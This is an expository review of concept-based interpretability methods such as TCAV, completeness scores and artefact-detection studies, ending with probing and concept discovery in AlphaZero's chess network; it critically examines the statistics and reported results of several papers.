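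Some of the difference may also be chance. A concept that appears in 1% of the pictures has only about 60 examples in the part of Pascal used for training. Comparing vectors from two halves of the same collection would show how much of the disagreement is due to small samples. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend defining concepts with pictures similar to the network's training data, though they admit that few collections with concept labels exist. They tested each method on only one network.

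### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

With more concepts, an explanation would depend less on which ones a collection happens to include. But the network also has to be able to recognise those concepts. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilet, shower and bathtub suggests that the network first detects those objects and then infers the room.

To test this assumption, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes for the concepts on the activations of an ImageNet network. They compared the probes' performance with that of classifiers trained to recognise the classes. They measured both by normalised average precision, which adjusts for some concepts being rarer than others. A probe scores 100% if it ranks all pictures with the concept above all pictures without it. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, the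 medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

The concepts in actual explanations were also often harder to recognise than the scenes they explained. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ten random scenes with a method that splits each prediction into contributions from concept vectors and a remainder. For every scene, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, ranging from toilets at 39.9% to screen doors at 9.6%.

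They argue that an explanation based on a concept can be correct only if the concept is easy to learn. This goes too far, because a network can combine several unreliable signs into a reliable answer. For example, a majority vote of five independent detectors that are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time. The comparison between concepts and classes is also uneven, since a classifier adjusts all its layers to recognise its classes, while a probe for a concept can use only activations that training has already fixed. Even so, if a probe can hardly detect screen doors, they are a doubtful explanation for why the network recognises a bathroom. The screen-door label may simply tend to appear with bathrooms in the example images.

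### How many concepts people can use

More concepts also make an explanation harder to read. NetDissect uses 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts a person can handle. Each participant saw ten pictures and marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 each contained. These marks were used to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the participant then guessed which scene the network had predicted. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

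| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest on the participant's marks was the network's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct concept labels lead to that answer, so perfect marking would have given 100%. The gap of more than 35 percentage points therefore comes from differences between the participants' marks and the labels.

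The concept groups did slightly better than the group with example pictures, but individual accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point difference between the eight-concept group and the example-picture group has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance.

Participants also chose how many concepts they preferred, after seeing how often explanations of each size matched the network. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but note that developers debugging a network might accept longer explanations than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The limit comes mostly from the preferences, since predictions were only about one percentage point less accurate with 32 concepts than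 with 8.

TCAV reduces this burden because the user doesn't have to find the concepts in each picture and can test one concept at a time. But a user who wants to cover most of what a layer represents may need far more than 32 concepts, and would then have to summarise the results before most people could use them.

### Altering the concept pictures

So far, the examples have differed because somebody chose different photographs. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, kept the same photographs and altered them so slightly that a person would hardly notice. For each concept picture x, they searched for a change δ that minimises

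‖f(x + δ) − μ‖

where f gives the activation at the chosen layer and μ is the average activation of some other set of pictures. They limited the change in any pixel value to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. To hide a concept's influence, they used the average of 1,000 unrelated pictures as μ. To make a concept look important when it isn't, they used the average for a concept that is.

Their score is the average sensitivity, not the share of positive sensitivities, and they used the same network throughout. When they altered the pictures of scaly textures, the score of "scaly" fell for several snake classes, by amounts that varied between layers. They also moved pictures of corgis towards the average for honeycombed textures, and the score of "corgi" for the honeycomb class then rose in all six layers they plotted.

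Repeating the test with new comparison pictures doesn't protect against altered concept pictures. Brown and Kvinge used 70 different random sets, and the results were consistent because the altered concept pictures were the same each time. An attacker also doesn't need access to the network under test. Striped pictures that Brown and Kvinge altered using one network also lowered the score for zebras in two networks of different designs, in all but one of the layers they tested.

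The attack alters the concept pictures so that they still look striped to a person but no longer activate the network as striped pictures normally do. TCAV's vector correctly summarises the activations, but the label "striped" no longer fits them. This matters most when a company supplies the concept pictures for an audit of its own network. Auditors could largely prevent the attack by collecting their own pictures and keeping them secret.

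Brown and Kvinge also found that ordinary random noise in the concept pictures changed the scores, which gives honest users more reason to worry than the attack does. Noise also changed the drawings made by a method that uses a concept vector to show what a neuron responds to. On their measure of visual difference, drawings from two clean sets of pictures were 0.26 apart. Noise moved the drawings by 1.14 to 1.21, only a little less than the attack, which searched carefully for δ and moved them by 1.34 to 1.39.

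The choice of comparison pictures is another weak point. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call it "rather arbitrary", since any pictures without the concept will do, even pure noise. In one test, they defined "blue" by contrast with noise, so the vector could also represent anything else that distinguishes the blue pictures from noise.

In their own attack, they choose a sign for each class and search for a vector that gives as many of that class's sensitivities as possible that sign. They could shift the sensitivities of three classes in a ResNet-18 in different combinations of directions. As they describe it, the search adjusts the vector directly rather than the pictures. This is much easier, because in a layer with thousands of numbers, some vector produces any given combination of signs as long as the gradients are linearly independent. The attack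 is a worst case and doesn't show that someone could produce such a vector with believable comparison pictures.

### Random variation in vectors and scores

Even without an attacker, two analysts who draw random comparison pictures from the same collection will get somewhat different vectors. In Wenkmann and Garreau's zebra tests, this variation shrank as the number of random pictures, N, grew. They also proved that the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, assuming that the vector approaches a fixed limit and that some further technical conditions hold. Their tests on text, tables and image-text models roughly agreed with this.

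As the analyst adds random pictures, the TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is m, and sampling N random pictures adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ/√N. The chance of a positive sign is then Φ(√N × m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If m is 0.1σ, this chance rises from 69% with 25 random pictures to 98% with 400, so more pictures help. But if m is zero, the chance stays at 50% however many pictures the analyst adds.

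This matters more in some networks than in others. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves to the variance of the score as N increased. In one layer of ResNet-50, the curve for zebras levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would seldom change a conclusion. In one layer of a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the corresponding curve levels off at about 0.15.

They advise averaging scores over several runs, which means dividing a fixed supply of random pictures into several sets. But for a stable vector, they recommend putting all the pictures into one set and taking the difference of averages, which varied least for a given amount of computing time.

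### Replacing the count of signs

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with splitting the pictures even for scores. They prefer to estimate one vector from all of them and to change the score. α-TCAV replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth curve:

score = average of Φ(κ × S/τ) over the pictures in the class

Here τ is the standard deviation of the picture's sensitivity S under random sampling, and κ sets how steep the curve is. A sensitivity that is close to zero relative to τ counts as about one half. As κ grows, the curve approaches TCAV's jump from 0 to 1.

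Schnoor, Said and colleagues propose two values of κ. With κ = 1, each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior reason to favour any value. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average over s separate sets, and its variance is never larger. For a picture with no true sensitivity, the variance is about a third lower.

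The test used bird photographs, with ten visual attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the concept vector for each setting. Ordinary TCAV varied most, and α-TCAV with the second value of κ varied least. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so the benefit is mainly that α-TCAV expresses uncertainty more accurately. An analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most would gain little.

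α-TCAV takes the size of a sensitivity into account only relative to its uncertainty. In the earlier table, the five zebras had sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −5 and 0.3. If τ is 0.1 for each and κ = 1, α-TCAV gives 0.73 instead of 0.8. With enough example pictures to reduce τ to 0.01, it gives 0.8 again. Neither score reveals that the average sensitivity is −0.86. The new score therefore fixes the instability of TCAV's count but not its failure to measure the size of an effect.

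### Which pictures define the concept

A defender of TCAV could reply to all of this that analysts should simply use more pictures and better statistics. That would remove much of the random variation. For a vector computed as a difference of averages, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that the expected value is

average activation for the concept − average activation for the comparison pictures

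and that the variance around it shrinks as both sets grow. But both averages depend on where the pictures come from. With unlimited pictures, the vector for "rock" from ADE20k would settle on one direction and the vector from Pascal on another, and nothing in the statistics would bring the two together.

The bird experiment shows this. Some attributes are more common in some species, so a vector computed from all pictures with an attribute minus all those without it partly represents species. Schnoor, Said and colleagues therefore made a second reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. The share of pictures with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. With more example pictures, some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced answer, because they were becoming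 more precise estimates of the first reference's answer. Schnoor, Said and colleagues say that smoothing cannot remove this kind of confounding.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing example images that match the network's training data, which rules out some poor choices but not others. The examples for "striped" could be swatches of striped cloth, striped animals of any kind, or the same animal with and without its stripes. These represent different properties, and no fact about the network determines which one the analyst means. If she wants to know whether the network would still recognise a zebra without stripes, the third is the most relevant, and pairs of edited photographs would show directly how the stripes change the activation.

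Often the question is less precise, so the analyst can calculate the score with several reasonable sets of pictures. If the scores agree, her conclusion doesn't depend on which of those sets she chose. If they disagree even with plenty of pictures in each set, she should report each set with its score, because readers couldn't tell from a single score for "striped" that it depended on her choice of pictures.

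## Hidden artefacts in training images: what a user who does not know the concept can find

In the experiments so far, the researchers already had a concept to test. Kim and colleagues wrote the captions on the cab pictures themselves, so they knew to compare "caption" with "image". An auditor often doesn't know which concept to test. Suppose an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and the network has learned to rely on a tag that one hospital puts on its films. She has no reason to think of tags. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether TCAV and two other kinds of explanation would help someone in her position. Been Kim, TCAV's first author, is again a co-author.

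### Planting the artefact

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They made three artefacts: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To make a network rely on an artefact, they added it to the training images of a single class, for instance by pasting the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.

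They then checked that the network had learned to rely on the artefact. They added the artefact to pictures that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the affected class, and counted how often the network switched to that class. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they called the network "spurious". If it switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact and every class, they called it "normal". This is better evidence than the approximate ground truth in the caption experiment, because only the artefact changes in each picture.

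With both kinds of network, they could test what a user would see in three situations. If she suspects the artefact and looks at pictures that contain it, does the explanation point to it? If she doesn't suspect it and looks only at ordinary pictures, does the explanation for a spurious network differ from that for a normal one? Does the explanation ever indicate that the artefact matters when the network doesn't use it?

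### TCAV with and without the right concept

For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A radiologist labelled the example pictures, and Adebayo and colleagues trained each concept vector 100 times. They compared sets of TCAV scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

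When the artefact itself was tested as a concept, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. The scores for the ordinary concepts alone did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks for any of the three artefacts.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. If each set contained six scores, one per region, the test could reach significance only if the two sets hardly overlapped. But there is also good reason to expect similar scores. Suppose a layer computes b, which measures how immature the wrist looks, and t, which is 1 if the X-ray has a tag and 0 if it doesn't. A normal network computes the pre-puberty logit as 2b, and a spurious network computes it as 2b + 10t. The sensitivity to the wrist direction is 2 in both, so the engineer would learn nothing about the tag by measuring the wrist's influence more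 precisely. For X-rays without a tag, even the logits are the same.

A real network that can rely on a tag may learn less about wrists, which would change the wrist's score. The engineer would still have trouble noticing the change, because she has no normal copy of the network to compare it with.

The missed blur is a different kind of failure, because the analyst had named the right concept. Blurring may move the activation in different directions depending on the background, in which case no single vector would represent it well. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem when sorting their networks by blurring the background and watching the prediction change. When an artefact is easy to add to a picture, this test is more direct than TCAV and needs no concept vector.

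### Saliency maps and influential training pictures

In the paper's abstract, Adebayo and colleagues warn that some explanations point to artefacts that the network doesn't use. This warning is about feature attribution, the family of methods that produce saliency maps, not TCAV. They tested four such methods and measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlights only the artefact, where 1 means identical. For spurious networks, the similarity was 0.47 to 0.88 across methods and tasks when the artefact was a tag, but only 0.13 to 0.35 when it was blur. Maps from normal networks also resembled the ideal map for the tag, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network.

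Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, since it did not indicate that normal networks relied on the artefacts. Their account of the underlying test is hard to follow, because they report that the normal and spurious networks' scores were statistically indistinguishable, which by their own definition would suggest false alarms.

The remaining method ranks the training pictures by how much each one influenced the network's error on a given test picture. If the test picture contained the artefact, more of the top-ranked training pictures from a spurious network contained it too. To find the artefact this way, a user would have to pick such a test picture and notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common. A standard quality check measures the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the test picture's own class. This share went up for spurious networks,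 so a user could mistake the artefact's influence for a sign of quality.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told about possible artefacts and others were not. These are the median ratings:

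| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group that rejected the spurious network had TCAV scores and had been warned what to look for. Without the warning, participants with any of the three explanations gave it a median rating of 3, which was lower than the 4 from participants who saw only predictions but was not a rejection. One-point differences between medians are hard to interpret here, because participants who were told about artefacts but saw only predictions rated the spurious network higher than the normal one.

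Users can also do worse with an explanation than without one. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of computer-drawn animal by the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour also partly predicted its kind, by design. They then changed one attribute at a time to find out what the network used. Changing the legs flipped 42% of its predictions, and changing the colour flipped 7%.

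Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's activations, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. This group answered correctly about 32% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether the colour, the shape or the legs mattered. Another group saw no explanation, only 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, and answered correctly 81% of the time.

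The highlighted regions did poorly, but Sixt and colleagues did not test TCAV, which would have given a separate score for colour. The sorted pictures weren't a full solution either, because only 59% of the group that saw them judged colour correctly. All the participants were also given a list of the five attributes, which made their task easier than that of an engineer who has never thought about tags.

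### Replacing the person with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful, concluding in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

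| Explanation | dSprites, all pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, pictures from unaffected classes without the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that a saliency map of an unaffected shape, in a picture with no artefact, was enough to identify a spurious network almost every time. Cardozo and colleagues say that people looking at these maps would see no obvious sign that the network was spurious.

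Concepts did worst for five of the six combinations of artefact and dataset. The concept method was Concept Model Extraction, which reads concepts from a network's activations, so we can infer little about TCAV from these figures. Cardozo and colleagues attribute the method's better results on pictures with the artefact to the artefact being easier to read from a network that relies on it. That explanation holds only if the artefact was one of the concepts being read, and an engineer who doesn't know about the tag can't include it.

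They also criticise how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they tried those measures on made-up explanations, saliency maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for agreement with the right answer, while perfect maps scored 1.000. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two images of random noise, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. The criticism is stronger for the comparison of ordinary pictures. For the tag, saliency maps of these pictures from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.75, which is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps from two normal networks would be.

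The two papers' main results are compatible despite their contradictory titles, because the studies measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues looked for differences that could alert a user who has never seen the artefact at work. Cardozo and colleagues looked for any difference that a classifier could learn from 140 networks already labelled as spurious or normal. The classifier didn't need the artefact's name, but it had learned from many networks with the same artefact. Anyone who can make 70 networks that rely on a hospital tag already knows about the tag. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on stripes and try it on networks that rely on squares. If it still worked, it could warn a user that something was wrong, though the user would still have to find out what.

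### Why a list of tests has no natural end

A TCAV test of a named concept can provide evidence for or against the claim that the network relies on that concept, to the extent that the vector represents it correctly. A list of such results can't show that the network relies on nothing else. Six high scores for the wrist and finger joints don't show how much the network relies on the tag.

The gradient is a partial check, as it was for stripes in the layer with two numbers. In the spurious network above, the gradient is (2, 10), so the wrist direction accounts for only about 4% of its squared length. But in a real layer, six concept vectors would probably leave most of the gradient unaccounted for even in a normal network.

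Other researchers try to find the candidates automatically. *S²COPE* (2026) reports that its method described coloured calibration patches in skin photographs without being given their names. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that a network relies on but that rarely occur with the class in unbiased pictures. Adebayo and colleagues tried an older method that cuts pictures into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and failed on stripes and blur.

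### Completeness scores

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a list of concepts leaves out. The researchers point out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still fall far short of explaining a network's predictions. Their extreme example is a network that answers "yes" if an odd number of on-off properties are on. If each property is on half the time, someone who knows all but one of them can still only guess the answer.

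To compute their completeness score, one takes the dot product of the activation with each concept vector, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. (In a convolutional layer, this happens separately for each region of the picture.) A small new network, g, learns to turn these few numbers back into a full activation. The original network's later layers process that activation as usual, and one counts how often the answer is correct:

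completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

A completeness score of 0 means predictions made from the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they recover all of the network's accuracy. In one test, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and four automatically found concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is 50% accurate, predictions from the concepts alone were about 89% accurate.

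*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests calculating this score after TCAV and labelling more concepts if it is too low. This is sound advice because, if g has trained well and still can't recover the network's answers, the listed concepts lack something the network needs.

A high score is much weaker evidence, as the hospital tag shows. Suppose every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, no other X-ray does, and the network uses only the tag, t. The same layer also has b, which is now 1 for an immature wrist and 0 otherwise. The engineer lists one concept, "immature wrist". Because b and t are always equal on these X-rays, g only has to learn to set t to the value of b. The later layers then receive t = 1 whenever the wrist is immature, and the network always answers correctly. Completeness is 1, although changing the wrist in an X-ray would not change the network's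 answer.

This happens because the score measures what one can predict from the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves this for the simplest case, where there is one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output. In that case, the concept-dependent part of the score is determined only by how common the concept is and by the network's average output with and without it. In Pearl's terms, this is association, the lowest of his three levels.

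Even meaningless concepts can score well if there are enough of them. A layer with 500 numbers is fully described by its dot products with any 500 independent directions, whatever those directions stand for. Similarly, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that in networks designed to answer from concept scores, linearly separable classes very probably remain separable when the activation is replaced by its dot products with random vectors, provided the number of vectors is of the same order as the size of the layer.

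Even with fewer concepts, a concept's score can carry information about something other than that concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term "task leakage" for information about the class that is in a concept's representation but isn't attributable to the concept. For example, the score for "wrist" might be slightly higher whenever an X-ray has a tag, and g could learn to use that difference.

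The definition of completeness also has a gap, because it compares accuracy on the true labels rather than agreement with the network. If the network misclassifies 10% of film reviews and the version rebuilt from concepts misclassifies a different 10%, completeness is 1 even though the two disagree on 20% of the reviews.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, one still has to change something, such as its input. Yeh and colleagues did this with the film reviews by adding five short phrases typical of one concept to the end of each review. The network's average output, where low means negative, was 0.516 before the change. Phrases for a concept made up of direct insults to the film lowered it to 0.103, while phrases for a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet their ConceptSHAP method, which divides the completeness score among the concepts, gave the milder concept the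 larger share, 0.306 against 0.280. They suggest that the milder concept helps to recognise weakly negative reviews that the other concept misses. If so, it contributes more to recovering the network's accuracy even though adding its phrases to a review changes the output less.

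## AlphaZero: testing a chess network for human concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Any human concepts inside it can't have come from human examples, so it is a good place to test how much of a network human concepts can describe. AlphaZero plays better than any person and may rely on patterns that people have no word for. An engineer who had never thought of hospital tags would understand the problem once somebody pointed one out, but people might not understand one of these patterns even after being shown it.

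AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a chess position and gives a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. A search program uses the network repeatedly to explore continuations before choosing a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined only the network. AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from both parts together, so the study leaves out some of what produces it.

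### Chess concepts as formulas

TCAV defines a concept with example pictures, but a chess concept can be defined with a formula. McGrath and colleagues treat any function that assigns a number to a position as a concept. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers wrote such formulas by hand. The researchers added 116 of their own, including pins, forks and many features of pawn structure.

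A formula can label any number of positions consistently, so the definition no longer depends on which examples somebody collected, though it still depends on who wrote the formula. In a longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) call the choice of Stockfish 8 arbitrary, since another program would score king safety or threats differently.

They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested it on 30,000 others. A layer of this network has 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board, so a probe could easily fit accidents in the data. To prevent this, they minimised

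average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights)

The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, so each probe uses only a small part of the layer. They repeated this for every concept, at each of 20 layers, and at many points during a million steps of training. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

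A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy is rescaled so that guessing also scores 0.

### What the probes could read

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | Very low early in training; r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Could the opponent checkmate in one move? | Accuracy rises through the whole trained network |
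| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | In the trained network, accuracy peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low even at its best |
| Number of pieces each side has | Readable everywhere, including from the input |

Many concepts were hard to predict from any layer of the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, prediction accuracy rose quickly across the first layers and usually levelled off by the tenth.

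The controls make it unlikely that the probes computed the concepts themselves. Like Hermann and Lampinen, McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the untrained network. They also ran them directly on the input. Probes they trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

The network's play changed at about the same time. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied the games before he saw the other results. He thought the 32,000-step version valued the pieces much more accurately, and that king safety was the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. His judgement is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on probes.

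In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe for Stockfish's total score was too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish can leave such exchanges out of its formula because its search follows them to the end. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, which may be halfway through an exchange, so it is more useful for its network to represent what comes next.

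A probe's failures are harder to interpret. Most of the concepts that the probes could not read involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probe's weights is part of the reason, because a probe has to track more pawns than pieces of any other type. A drop in probe accuracy in later layers may mean that the network has discarded the information, or only that a linear probe can no longer read it.

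The levelling off after the tenth layer suggests that human concepts don't capture everything the network computes. McGrath and colleagues think the later layers either choose moves or compute something not covered by the concepts they tested. They also split activations into parts without using labels, and most of the parts from later layers remain unexplained. Some may be concepts nobody has named, but others could be by-products of the method with no meaning in chess.

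### From readable to used

None of this shows that AlphaZero uses the concepts when it evaluates a position. McGrath and colleagues say their methods represent "correlation and not causation". They did compare the concepts with the network's output, by predicting the network's value for a position from a weighted sum of concept scores. The weights for pieces settled close to their conventional chess values. King safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight from 32,000 training steps onwards, while imbalance ended with almost none.

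That formula relates labels to outputs and ignores the computation between them. Suppose two networks each have a layer that computes m for material and k for king safety. The first network's value is tanh(m) and the second's is tanh(m + k), where tanh keeps the value between −1 and 1. A probe can recover k equally well from both. If the side with more material also tends to have the safer king, a formula based on king safety alone will give it a positive weight in both networks, even though the first doesn't use k to compute its value. Adding material to the formula corrects the mistake here, but an analyst can only add concepts she has thought of.

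A sensitivity test would directly distinguish the two networks, because the value's rate of change along k is zero in the first and positive in the second. To run this test on AlphaZero, one could take the probe's vector for king safety and calculate the value's gradient along that vector for many positions, as TCAV does with logits.

The sparse probes might supply poor vectors for this purpose. McGrath and colleagues imagine part of a layer that is active on the square of any queen that can be captured. A sparse probe might keep only the squares where queens are captured most often. A step along its vector would then signal a queen in danger on all those squares at once, which rarely happens in a real game.

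Changing one concept without changing another is no easier when you edit the position instead of the activation. For example, if a queen stands between its king and an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, carried out an intervention of this general kind on AlphaZero. They used a set of puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme, and found a vector for each theme. They then replaced the activation z with

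(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where v is the theme's vector and α and β set the size of the change. For some settings, the network then chose a correct move more often in puzzles on that theme. The gain was largest for the vectors that best identified their theme in new positions.

This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the network uses the concept, because changing the activation changed the moves. But the formula also shrinks the original activation. The best value of β was 0.01, so with α = 0.5 the activation falls to half its length, and the added step is 0.5% as long as the original activation. Some of the gain could come from the shrinking, and setting β to zero would test this. Better vectors gave better results, which suggests that the direction matters too, but those vectors also belong to different themes with different puzzles.

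### Vectors from AlphaZero's own preferences

The puzzle themes were still human ones. Schut and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and for that they replaced human labels with the program's own choices. During its search, AlphaZero prefers one line of play to others. They took the activations z⁺ along the preferred line and z⁻ along a clearly worse one, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

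v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move

For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Of all the vectors that meet the conditions, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size. (A vector of zeros meets the conditions as printed, so in practice the calculation must require some margin.)

Suppose the preferred line produces the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the worse line produces (1, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting the worse line's activations from the preferred line's gives (1, 0) and (2, −1). The vector (1, 0) has a positive dot product with both differences, so it represents something the preferred line has more of at each move. In a layer this large, some vector nearly always meets such conditions, so finding one is little evidence by itself of a meaningful concept. Many of the vectors applied only to the position they came from, or represented concepts that players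 already know.

In the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe how they narrowed down the vectors. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas the program learned late.

Next, they tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected positions that satisfy the concept's conditions and chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They trained the student to copy the final version's moves in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, students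 trained on a concept's positions also got better at random positions, so part of the benefit may come from these positions being useful for learning chess in general.

The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In layer 19, the positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they used, directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original vectors.

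Because the novelty score compares games rather than what players know, an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to play could count as novel. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is hard to judge without a description of the concept in words, which their method doesn't provide.

### Teaching grandmasters

Four of the world's best players (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) each worked on three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried four new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

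| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The journal prints the fourth player's last result as 7 of 15, but only 7 of 16 fits the percentage beside it.)

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but 0.12 looks too small. With 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. An improvement is still likely, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

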